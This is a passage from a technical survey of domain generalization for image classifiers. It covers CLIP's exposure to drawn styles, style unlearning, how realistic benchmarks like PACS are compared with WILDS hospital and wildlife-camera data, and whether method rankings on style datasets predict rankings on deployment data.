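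Using AlignmentScore to explain success is also somewhat circular. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class with the highest cosine similarity, and AlignmentScore is that similarity for the correct class. It measures how well CLIP learned to recognise an image but can't explain why. Teterwak and colleagues state that they make no assumption about how the alignment arose.

The images that CLIP matched poorly also seem to be hard for other models. On Office-Home, a DINOv2 backbone, which learned without captions, scored 87.4% on the well-matched images and 58.9% on the poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that CLIP and DINOv2 learned from similar web images. Wrong labels and crowded scenes would also make images hard for both models.

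### Controlling the styles and classes that CLIP sees

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) examined exposure more closely by choosing both the styles and the classes in CLIP's training data. They started with ImageNet-Captions, which has about half a million captioned images, nearly all photos, and added photos from DomainNet. They then added different selections from DomainNet's other five domains, with captions made from the class names.

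Each test used images of 15 classes, including banana, lion and saxophone, in a single style. The models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes, and every model's training data included photos of the 15. The training sets for a given test style were about the same size.

| Training images | Clip art (%) | Infographics (%) | Paintings (%) | Game drawings (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
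| Photos only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photos and the other four styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photos and the test style, without the 15 classes in that style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photos and all five styles, without the 15 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Photos and all five styles, with all classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

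Training on other styles improved accuracy on an unseen style, at least when that style was clip art or sketches. For sketches, it closed about two fifths of the gap between a model trained only on photos and one trained on all the styles. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and game drawings added little. Other styles did not help with paintings, perhaps because paintings contain much of the same detail as photos.

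More surprisingly, seeing sketches of the other 330 classes did not help with sketches of the 15 test classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects outside DomainNet's 345 classes, which the models could not give as wrong answers. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, well above the 30.1% for a model that had seen no sketches from DomainNet. Familiarity with a style can therefore help even with objects that the model has never seen in that style.

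For game drawings, however, a model trained on all five styles recognised 50.7% of images from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of those from the 15 other classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions naming the style encouraged CLIP to treat game drawings as a separate category. Using only neutral captions such as "an image of a lion" brought the features of the different styles closer together, but accuracy on those 15 classes fell to 0.7%.

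For each class and style, they then identified the neurons in the network that most affected the prediction and the connections between them. Game drawings shared fewer of these neurons and connections with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. The network seems to have processed game drawings partly through separate neurons and connections, so what it had learned about lions in photos was of little use for recognising a lion in a game drawing.

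Most of these results also held with other image encoders, a different loss function and larger base datasets. One of the larger datasets, CC12M, is another example of domain contamination. A model trained on CC12M and only the photos from DomainNet recognised 48.3% of the test sketches, compared with 19.6% when ImageNet-Captions replaced CC12M. CC12M is much larger than ImageNet-Captions, but it also contains many sketches and clip-art images.

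### Why the studies seem to disagree

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions in the training data account for much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, whereas Teterwak and colleagues found that similar training images predict little about accuracy. The results differ mostly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed an entire style and retrained, while Teterwak and colleagues left the training data alone and compared test images by how similar each was to its closest training image. When the training data contains millions of sketches, the distance to the nearest one may matter very little.

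An earlier result by Mayilvahanan and others fits this explanation. In 2023, they removed the LAION images most similar to several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and found that CLIP still did well on those tests. The later paper found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

How well CLIP learned a kind of image depends partly on what it saw in training, so the two explanations don't really conflict. Kempf and colleagues' results on game drawings show that exposure to a style isn't enough, because the model must also connect that style with what it knows from others. AlignmentScore probably captures some of this, along with vague labels and crowded scenes. Computing the score with a CLIP model trained only on LAION-Natural would directly test whether exposure to renditions works by improving alignment. If it does, the scores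 should fall much more for sketches than for photos.

### Making CLIP forget a style

Retraining a large model without certain styles is expensive, so Son and colleagues tried to approximate it through unlearning, which is further training intended to remove something a model has learned. They wanted to know how fine-tuning methods perform when the model can no longer rely on having seen many styles.

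They attached a small classifier to CLIP's image encoder and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise. Using the gradient reversal from DANN, they simultaneously trained the encoder to make this impossible, so that its features for DomainNet images would resemble its features for noise. To preserve CLIP's other abilities, they continued normal training on 595,000 captioned images from CC3M, a smaller dataset related to CC12M. They also trained a control model on the same captioned images without the unlearning.

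| Test images | Original CLIP (%) | Control (%) | After unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet real (photos) | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet clipart | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet painting | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet sketch | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet infograph | 41.6 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
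| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Mean of 33 datasets (without DomainNet) | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and tested it on the 33 datasets, which include every domain of PACS and Office-Home but none of DomainNet. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet using its images and class names. Before unlearning, this score had a correlation of −0.76 with the benefit of fine-tuning. For the image part alone, the correlation was only −0.10, so unfamiliar classes seem to have mattered more than unfamiliar-looking images.

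After unlearning, methods that keep a model close to its pretrained state did badly on some of the more distant datasets. One of them, MIRO, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8% to 74.1% but lowered it on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 52.7% to 33.2%. Son and colleagues' method, CLIP-DCA, trains one part of the network to recognise styles and another to classify objects without using that information. It reached 62.2% on ImageNet-R.

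CLIP-DCA's advantage is smaller when ordinary fine-tuning uses the same extra images. CLIP-DCA used captioned images from CC3M during fine-tuning, while the ordinary fine-tuning in the main comparison did not. With those images, ordinary fine-tuning scored 57.5% on ImageNet-R, up from 52.6%. CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 computer-generated images in 512 styles, including charcoal sketches, cartoons and comic books. This may be a sensible way to prepare a model for new styles, but it means that sketches and cartoons were not unseen styles in the tests.

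### Is unlearning a fair substitute for never having seen a style?

The forgetting was far from complete. The unlearned model kept about 80% of the control's accuracy on DomainNet's sketches and 87% on its paintings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues left renditions out of training, CLIP kept only about 45% of its average accuracy on renditions. The two experiments used different training data and tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that unlearning was much less effective than leaving the images out.

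A more serious doubt is whether the model forgot sketches as a style. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell by 11.7 points relative to the control, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 0.8 points. Both should have fallen substantially if the model had forgotten the style, so it seems to have lost some of its ability to recognise DomainNet's images in particular. Accuracy on DomainNet's photos also fell, by 7.4 points, because the procedure treated the whole dataset as something to forget. The images meant to preserve CLIP's abilities may also have worked against the forgetting, since Kempf and colleagues note that CC3M contains some non-photographic images.

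A procedure designed to remove particular styles would be a better substitute, but CLIP's features make this difficult. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Kawamura, Goto and colleagues, 2025) tries to make models like CLIP fail on chosen styles while still recognising the others. It gives the example of a self-driving car that should respond to real cars but not to illustrated ones on advertisements. Because features for different styles overlap heavily, training a model to fail on one style tends to affect the others too.

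Kawamura and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that trained the model to give correct answers for the styles it should keep and assign equal probabilities to all classes for the style it should forget. On Office-Home, with one domain to forget, the baseline model still recognised about 60% of the images in that domain. Their method, which first pushes the features of different styles apart, reduced this to about 36%, while accuracy on the remaining domains fell only from 80% to 78%.

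Even a model that had completely unlearned a style by this measure would not be equivalent to one that had never seen it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' photo-trained CLIP could still recognise some renditions, because part of what it learned from photos also applied to them. A model trained to fail on sketches may lose this ability too. Pushing the styles apart also requires showing the model many examples of the style it is supposed not to know. Unlearning can therefore remove too little or too much, and finding out which requires a comparison model that never saw the style.

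Training such comparison models is feasible at a modest scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained about 28 CLIP models in roughly 8,000 hours of A100 GPU time, or less than 300 hours per model. Their photo-trained model averaged only 40% on the cleaned photo tests, so its results may not apply to the much stronger backbones used in practice. Unlearning can start from those backbones, which makes it useful for checking how much a fine-tuning method depends on pretrained knowledge. Training on filtered data is more reliable for measuring accuracy on a style that a model has never seen.

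## Do changes of style resemble the shifts that deployed systems meet?

A change of style resembles some practical shifts more than others. When a hospital stains its tissue samples a different colour, the correct labels stay the same, as they do when a horse is drawn as a cartoon instead of photographed. When ecologists put a camera in a new forest, however, the mix of animals changes as well as the scenery, and PACS was not built to test a change in that mix. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone needs a classifier to work on a style it wasn't trained on.

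### The scarcity argument

Li and colleagues thought the older photo benchmarks were poorly motivated. If a classifier fails on photos from a new camera, its developers can collect more photos from that camera, or photos varied enough to cover every camera. Either would make domain generalization unnecessary. But for sketches and particular styles of art, too few examples may exist to train a good model. It then makes sense to train on plentiful images, such as photos, and apply the model to the scarce ones.

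The argument is strongest for individual art styles, because a painter who died leaving 50 canvases can't paint any more. It is weaker for the broad styles in PACS, because people can draw sketches on request, as players of Quick, Draw! did for the drawings in DomainNet.

The claim about photos is also too general, because photos can be plentiful while labels are scarce. Hundreds of thousands of camera traps, automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, are active worldwide. Only a small subset of them have labelled images, according to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). Hospitals similarly accumulate tissue slides in their normal work, but pathologists have to mark the tumours by hand. The scarcity argument therefore also supports tests on some kinds of photo.

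### Where depiction varies in practice

Some tasks do involve several kinds of depiction. Someone might draw a chair to search a catalogue of photos, or a museum might want to find every painting that contains a dog. Li and colleagues cite research on matching sketches to photos, matching art to photos, and using recognizers trained on photos to find objects in art. This is evidence that researchers are interested in such tasks, but not that deployed systems perform them, and most of the cited work involves only two styles.

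These tasks also differ from the PACS test. A sketch search may have to find the particular chair that someone drew, so recognising that it is a chair isn't enough. Its developers know in advance that users will submit sketches, so they can include sketches in the training data.

A deployed system might also match customers' photos to a shop's product pictures. The Product and Real-World domains in Office-Home come close to this use, as do the Amazon and webcam domains in Office-31. But all four domains consist of photos, so they give little reason to test on paintings or cartoons.

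Ignoring style could be dangerous for a self-driving car. In Kawamura and colleagues' hypothetical example, a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style would give the label "car" to both a real car and one drawn on an advertisement. Training methods that hide the domain, such as DANN, would remove information that could help tell the two apart. Recognising style would not fully solve the problem, since many advertisements show photographs of cars.

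### Why not label some cartoons?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. They also question why a network trained only on realistic photos should recognise cartoons. The task in PACS is slightly less strange, because the network also trains on paintings and sketches.

The speed of DomainNet's annotation supports their reply. Annotation yielded about 170 usable images an hour. At that rate, labelling 100 cartoons for each of the seven PACS classes would take about four hours. Few developers would accept a large loss of accuracy to save four hours of work. The reply is less convincing for a rare art style, where a class may not have 100 examples to label.

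Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests. Later papers make a similar distinction. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) tests on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but calls the wildlife photos of Terra Incognita a realistic use case. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same datasets and also associates Terra Incognita with real-world scenarios.

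The style datasets also shape how researchers explain the field. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) introduces domain generalization with cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs, then lists the shifts that matter for phone sensors, including changes of user, device, sensor position and environment. By its definition, a meaningful shift changes the process that generates the data, which a conversion of units does not. A change from photography to drawing would meet this definition, even if few deployed systems encounter it.

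### What makes a shift realistic?

The most detailed answer comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts between hospitals, cameras, regions, years and other practical conditions. They chose datasets that met three criteria:

- The shift causes a large drop in performance.
- The split between training and test data, and the measure of success, reflect a real use. The researchers consulted experts in each field about this.
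- The training data offer some means of coping with the shift, such as examples from several labelled domains, since no model can handle every possible change.

PACS meets the first and third criteria but falls short on the second, realism, which Koh and colleagues assess separately for the data, the task and the split. The images are real photos and drawings, but no obvious application needs to sort pictures into dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. The split is also unrealistic. Koh and colleagues compare such splits to training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it at night, even though any sensible developer would train it on both.

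Testing on an unseen domain is more natural when new domains keep appearing or when their data are expensive to collect. Ecologists constantly install new cameras, and a medical model trained at a few hospitals may later be used at hundreds. Developers would have to pay for labelled data at each new site, whereas they have to add cartoons to the training data only once.

Under the first criterion, Koh and colleagues left out real shifts that reduced performance only slightly, so WILDS supports only limited conclusions about real shifts in general. One omitted shift was between locations in object recognition for self-driving cars, which is similar to what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested. A realistic shift can therefore be a poor test of generalization if ordinary training already handles it.

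### A new hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS, the hospital dataset in WILDS, contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies validation data for choosing settings, and a fifth supplies the test data.

Koh and colleagues trained a network from random weights. It averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten repetitions that differed only in their random starting conditions. They had picked this hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the drop may be larger than a typical new hospital would cause.

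Earlier research suggests that the hospitals' images differ mainly in stain colour. This makes the shift similar to a mild change of style, because the appearance changes while the rule for recognising a tumour stays the same. However, a tissue image from a new hospital still has both colour and texture, though the colour is different, whereas a PACS sketch loses nearly all of both.

Labelling a few examples helps with new hospitals too. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half the gap to the 93.2% accuracy on the training hospitals. But that slide supplied roughly 5,000 patches, and a pathologist had to mark the tumour on it. Every new hospital would need the same work, and the model would need retraining.

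### A new wildlife camera

The wildlife dataset, iWildCam2020-WILDS, has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps. Each photo belongs to one of 182 classes, including "empty", which accounts for about a third of the photos. Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photos from 243 of the cameras and tested it on photos from 48 others. For comparison, they also tested it on photos that the training cameras had taken on different days from the training photos.

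They report accuracy but rely mainly on the macro F1 score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. For a class *c*, let precision *P*_c be the share of images labelled *c* that really show *c*, and recall *R*_c the share of images of *c* that the model finds. With *K* classes, the score is

$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 photos are empty and 10 show a rare cat. A model that labels every photo "empty" has an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 scores are about 0.95 for "empty" and 0 for the cat, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

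On new cameras, macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The shift would look almost harmless if judged only by accuracy, the usual measure for PACS. Conservationists often care most about rare species, so macro F1 is closer to what they need. The comparison is imperfect because the proportion of empty photos and the species present also vary between test sets.

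New cameras bring different light, angles and vegetation, but they also change how common each animal is. This can change the best answer even for an identical photo. If *x* is a blurred photo that might show an impala or a duiker, a small antelope, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{impala}\mid x)}{P(\text{duiker}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{impala})}{P(x\mid\text{duiker})}\times\frac{P(\text{impala})}{P(\text{duiker})}$$

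Suppose a duiker is twice as likely as an impala to produce such a photo, so the first ratio on the right is ½. If impalas are nine times as common as duikers at the training cameras, the odds are 4.5 to 1 in favour of an impala. If both are equally common at a new camera, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a duiker. P(Y|X), which domain generalization usually assumes to be stable, has changed even though neither animal looks any different.

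OoD-Bench estimates zero correlation shift for wildlife cameras, but its definition assumes the same class proportions in training and test data, so the estimate misses differences in how common each species is at each camera. Koh and colleagues suspect that their network also learned to associate particular species with particular locations. A dense forest background might then make the network more likely to predict whichever animal was common at one forest camera.

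### The two kinds of shift compared

| | Style datasets | Wildlife cameras | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled domains | 4 to 6 | 323 | 5 |
| What changes | Colour, texture, outline and sometimes setting | Light, angle, background and animals | Mainly stain colour, also patients and equipment |
| Class frequencies | Vary because of how researchers collected the images | Vary because different animals live near each camera | Balanced by the researchers |
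| Who can label new images | Almost anyone | People who know the species | Pathologists |
| Possible harm from an error | Depends on a use that the datasets don't specify | Wrong picture of a rare species | Missed tumour or false alarm |

A test with few domains gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on new ones. If the four PACS domains were a random sample of all possible styles, the scores for ordinary training in the first DomainBed release would give a 95% margin of about 15 points for average accuracy on a new style, compared with 0.7 points from the choice of test images. They aren't a random sample, so even that margin may be too narrow. The 48 test cameras give a much better idea of how accuracy varies across sites. Camelyon17-WILDS has only one test hospital, so it is no better than PACS for estimating this variation.

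Failures may also continue for longer when the shift is hard to see. *What's in a Latent?* describes the visual differences between PACS domains as stark, with changes in shapes, colours and edges. Anyone who notices that users are submitting sketches can collect some or switch the classifier off. A slight change in how tissue slides are stained is easier to overlook, because a pathologist can still read them.

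Class frequencies also vary in the style datasets. DomainNet, for example, has far fewer paintings of toothbrushes than photos of them. This partly reflects what artists like to paint, but it also depends on search engines and the annotators' choices. The class frequencies in Camelyon17-WILDS are less realistic than its origin suggests. Tumour patches are usually much rarer than normal ones, but Koh and colleagues made the two equally common so that average accuracy would be easier to interpret.

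Both kinds of dataset have the weakness that accuracy gives every error the same weight. On PACS, mistaking a horse for a dog counts the same as mistaking it for a guitar. On the hospital patches, a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm, although the first might delay treatment and the second might only lead to another check.

### Varying the context of photos

The domains in *NICO++*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, are contexts rather than artistic styles, though the photos don't come from a deployed system. The dataset has about 232,400 photos of 80 classes. Ten contexts apply to every class: water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each class also has ten contexts of its own, such as an action, a colour or a nearby object. The team searched for more than 32,000 combinations of class and context, and kept a photo only if two annotators agreed on both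 labels. Yu and colleagues used a smaller version of this dataset in their experiments.

Zhang and colleagues measured two kinds of shift. Covariate shift is a difference in the images themselves. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the densities of training and test images, and the loss for a prediction is at most 1, the ideal version of their measure is

$$M_{\text{cov}}=\frac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

Concept shift is a difference between the training and test rules for assigning labels, measured as the share of images that the two rules would label differently. This share depends on whether one counts training or test images, so the table gives both the smaller and the larger value.

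| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 ± 0.053 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 ± 0.049 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| VLCS | 0.256 ± 0.041 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 ± 0.031 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

By this measure, changing the context of photos shifts the images about as much as changing their style. Severe shifts therefore don't require drawings.

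The concept shift figures are harder to accept. The high values for PACS probably reflect the difficulty of generalizing across styles more than any disagreement about labels. People use the word "horse" the same way for photos and sketches, so the true labelling rule should hardly change between them. Zhang and colleagues estimated each rule with a network trained on the corresponding domains, so if a network trained on photos misclassifies sketches, its errors count as a difference between the rules.

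In the standard test on NICO++, a ResNet-50 trains on images from four contexts and is tested on two others. Ordinary training averaged 77.4% accuracy, while a model that also trained on images from the test contexts averaged 89.3%. The best of 19 specialised methods reached 79.2%. MixStyle, which mixes the image statistics that separate the PACS styles, scored only 71.0%. This suggests that changing style is a poor way to imitate changes of context.

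NICO++ also gives steadier results than PACS. With ordinary training, the standard deviation across random seeds was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. Using target data to choose settings gained 0.39 points on NICO++ and 2.66 on PACS, so the unfair advantage from doing this is smaller on NICO++.

The contexts in NICO++ may not be realistic domains. Koh and colleagues had already criticised the original NICO, which includes dogs at home and dogs on the beach, because its photos are realistic but the shifts between contexts may not be. Any ordinary collection of dog photos would include some taken on grass, so leaving all of those out is like training a pedestrian detector without night photos.

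### Tying classes to domains

In the usual PACS test, every class appears in every source domain. In practice, some classes may have labelled examples in only some domains. For instance, a species might appear at only a few cameras.

Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, show how badly this can affect a classifier. They trained a network on PACS paintings alone and tested it on sketches. Then they replaced the training paintings of giraffes with sketches of giraffes, and did the same for other classes, one at a time.

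| Classes shown as sketches in training | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7 |
| Giraffe | 13.3 |
| Giraffe and elephant | 55.7 |
| The above and dog | 73.9 |
| The above and guitar | 75.8 |
| The above and horse | 96.0 |
| The above and house | 96.5 |

When the only sketches in the training data were of giraffes, the network labelled every test sketch "giraffe". It had learned that the style identified the class, which was true of all its training images. The training data had become more similar to the test data, with the Fréchet Inception distance falling from 147.5 to 96.0, so a smaller distance between domains doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Kempf and colleagues' CLIP models seem to have made a similar mistake when their training data included sketches of other classes but no sketches of the test classes.

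Sivaprasad and colleagues built a benchmark called class-wise domain generalization, which holds out one randomly chosen style for each class. A network might train without dog sketches, horse photos and guitar cartoons, and then be tested on them. PACS allows 4⁷ = 16,384 such splits. They consider this more natural than the standard test, in which "suddenly, you are exposed to sketches one day".

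With ordinary training and the same type of network, accuracy on PACS was 89.1% in the standard test and 79.6% in the class-wise test. On DomainNet, the scores were 43.2% and 25.8%. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that the two tests aren't directly comparable, and these results come from a single random split of each dataset. Still, the class-wise scores were lower even though the network had trained on every style.

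Removing information about style helped more in the class-wise test, because style misleadingly predicts the class there. A method with DANN's gradient reversal scored 5.4 points below ordinary training in the standard PACS test but 6.6 points above it in the class-wise test. The researchers' method, which reached 88.8% in the class-wise test, finds the one-third of features that contribute most to predicting the style and sets them to zero before the network predicts the class.

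The class-wise test links classes to domains, as wildlife monitoring does, but it exaggerates the link. Every test image shows a combination of class and domain that is missing from the training data, whereas a real wildlife camera mostly photographs animals that are common nearby. The random setting of NICO++ is milder. Each class has two main contexts in training and a few images from twelve others, and a context linked to one class in training may appear with another in the test. Ordinary training scored 74.2% in this setting, compared with 78.0% in a setting without these misleading links.

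### Can an unrealistic benchmark still be useful?

Koh and colleagues call datasets such as PACS "important testbeds" because a well-defined, isolated shift allows controlled experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also accept that synthetic datasets are helpful tools. For example, researchers can replace only a photo's background to measure how much a classifier depends on it.

PACS offers less control than this, because its styles come partly from different collections, which differ in more than style. Restyling the same images would isolate style better. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) uses style transfer to create deliberate links between groups and styles, so researchers can study these links without relying on accidental ones.

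Another defence of style datasets is that they serve as a stress test. *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (2025) tests object detectors on driving scenes in different weather, which it treats as a continuous shift, and on clip art, watercolours and comics, which it treats as an abrupt shift. It describes the art images as a rigorous test under severe shift.

A severe test is informative about a milder shift only if both are difficult for the same reason. A classifier that recognises sketches by their outlines may still fail when the colour of a tissue stain changes. PACS is a reasonable stress test for dependence on texture and colour, but a poor one for changes in how often each animal appears, which can cause errors even if the classifier recognises every outline.

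Deployed systems also tend to meet several changes at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that most studies examine one shift at a time, which doesn't fully reflect real conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, also lists rare classes, unfamiliar categories and changes in the size and arrangement of objects, and warns that leaderboard progress can therefore overstate robustness.

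*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a deployed system's performance should specify the users, environments and conditions it covers. Developers of automated vehicles already do something like this by defining the roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle may operate. A stress test can reveal weaknesses outside those conditions, but it can't replace measurements within them.

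The severity of the test also depends on the model. DomainNet's game drawings still test models like CLIP severely, but most of PACS no longer does.

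## Do methods that succeed on style datasets succeed on deployment data?

In most comparisons, training methods don't rank in roughly the same order on style datasets, such as PACS and DomainNet, as on deployment data. A developer who can't test a classifier at every future hospital therefore can't assume that the method that does best on PACS or DomainNet will also do best at the hospitals. However, the order also varies between deployment datasets, and even between two experiments on the same dataset.

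The most direct evidence comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who ran the same implementations of several methods on DomainNet and on WILDS, the collection of datasets with realistic shifts. They studied domain adaptation, so they added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. In their experiments, they used only one type of unlabelled data for each dataset, from the target domains where possible.

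### How the methods use unlabelled images

FixMatch trains a network partly on its own predictions. Alongside ordinary training on labelled source images, it repeats these steps with batches of unlabelled images:

1. Make a mild change to each image, here a random horizontal flip, and let the network predict its class.
2. Ignore the image if the network's confidence is below a threshold, which Sagawa and colleagues varied between 0.7 and 0.95.
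3. Make a strong change to each remaining image, for example by rotating it, altering its contrast and blanking out a patch.
4. Train the network to give the strongly changed image the class it predicted in step 1.

Let *ŷ*ᵢ be the predicted class for image *x*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ the network's confidence and *s*(*x*ᵢ) the strongly changed image. With *L*_lab as the loss on the labelled images, the full loss is

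$$L = L_{\text{lab}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]\;\ell\big(f(s(x_i)),\,\hat y_i\big)$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network trained on photos gives a neat sketch of a dog the label "dog" with 95% confidence. FixMatch then trains it to give distorted versions of the sketch the same label, which may help with sketches it classified with low confidence. If the network labels the sketch "horse" with 95% confidence, the same procedure reinforces the mistake.

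Pseudo-Label, an older method, is similar but makes its prediction from the strongly changed image. Noisy Student separates the two stages. It trains a "teacher" network on the labelled images until it stops improving, uses it to label the other images, and then trains a "student" on both sets with strong changes applied to the images. The student becomes the teacher for a second round.

SwAV continues the network's pretraining on the unlabelled images without guessing their classes. It groups the images' features into clusters and trains the network to put two altered versions of the same image in the same cluster. The network is then fine-tuned on the labelled images as usual.

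### Results on sketches and deployment data

The table compares these methods with DANN and CORAL, which train a model to produce similar features across domains. Camelyon17 tests models on images from a new hospital, and iWildCam tests them on images from new wildlife cameras. FMoW contains satellite images labelled by type of building or land use. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images are later. The FMoW score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. The methods in every row except the first use strong image augmentation.

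| Method | DomainNet, photos to sketches (%) | Camelyon17 (%) | FMoW, worst region (%) | iWildCam (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no strong changes | 34.9 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary training | 35.9 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 33.6 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 39.4 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1 | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 50.2 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
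| Noisy Student | 39.7 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 38.2 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

FixMatch was by far the best method on sketches, where it beat ordinary training by 14.3 points, but it was 11.0 points worse than ordinary training at the new hospital and 2.7 points worse on the satellite images. DANN was 3.5 points better than ordinary training on sketches but 13.6 points worse at the hospital. Noisy Student and SwAV beat ordinary training on all three tests, and SwAV was the best method at the hospital, though it ranked fourth on sketches.

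No method beat ordinary training on the wildlife photos. The unlabelled photos came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them in the test set, so the methods could not adapt directly to the test cameras. No method beat ordinary training on PovertyMap either, where the task is to predict an area's wealth from satellite images of new countries. FixMatch scored lowest on that dataset.

The rankings of methods on sketches and on deployment data are almost unrelated. For the seven methods with strong image changes, Spearman's rank correlation with the DomainNet ranking is 0 for Camelyon17 (hospital data), 0 for FMoW (satellite images) and 0.32 for iWildCam (wildlife photos). The hospital and satellite rankings agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but the hospital and wildlife rankings don't (0.07). A ranking from one kind of deployment data may therefore predict the ranking on another kind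 no better than a ranking from sketches does.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation between runs was 7.4 points for ordinary training and 4.9 for FixMatch. With ten runs of each method, as in the original WILDS experiments, FixMatch's 11-point drop would be almost four times its standard error. Its drop on the satellite images is less certain.

The unlabelled images contained much more useful information than any method extracted. When Sagawa and colleagues added the true labels for these images to ordinary training, its score rose from 34.8% to 58.7% on FMoW and from 32.2 to 44.0 on iWildCam.

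### Why FixMatch's advantage disappeared

FixMatch starts training on its own predictions while the network is still inaccurate, whereas Noisy Student uses predictions from a fully trained teacher. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constantly updating the predicted labels harms generalization. But FixMatch also updated its labels constantly on DomainNet, so a difference between the datasets must also be part of the explanation.

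Pretraining is one such difference. The DomainNet network started from ImageNet weights, while the Camelyon17 network started from random ones and probably made much worse early predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the satellite network also started from ImageNet weights and FixMatch still did badly.

The number of classes may matter too. With two classes, a network's confidence is at least 50% even when it is guessing, which isn't far below a threshold of 70%. Confidence can fall much lower with DomainNet's 345 classes, so the threshold may filter out more of the early mistakes.

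Image augmentation helps with some shifts more than others. It includes random colour changes, which resemble differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Adding strong augmentation to ordinary training raised accuracy by 11.2 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17 but by only 1.0 on sketches. The Camelyon17 baseline used this augmentation, so it already had part of FixMatch's benefit.

### Limits of the comparison

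Sagawa and colleagues ran the DomainNet experiment only to check that their code worked. They tested one of the 30 possible pairs of source and target domains, training on photos and testing on sketches, so FixMatch might have a smaller advantage on paintings, or none on infographics.

They also chose the settings differently. For DomainNet they used labels from the target domain, which is common in adaptation research but, as they acknowledge, overestimates performance. For WILDS they used labelled data from a separate domain, such as another hospital. Target labels let a researcher reject settings that reinforce wrong predictions, which may explain some of FixMatch's success on sketches. They also used a ResNet-50 for DomainNet but a DenseNet-121 for the hospital and satellite images.

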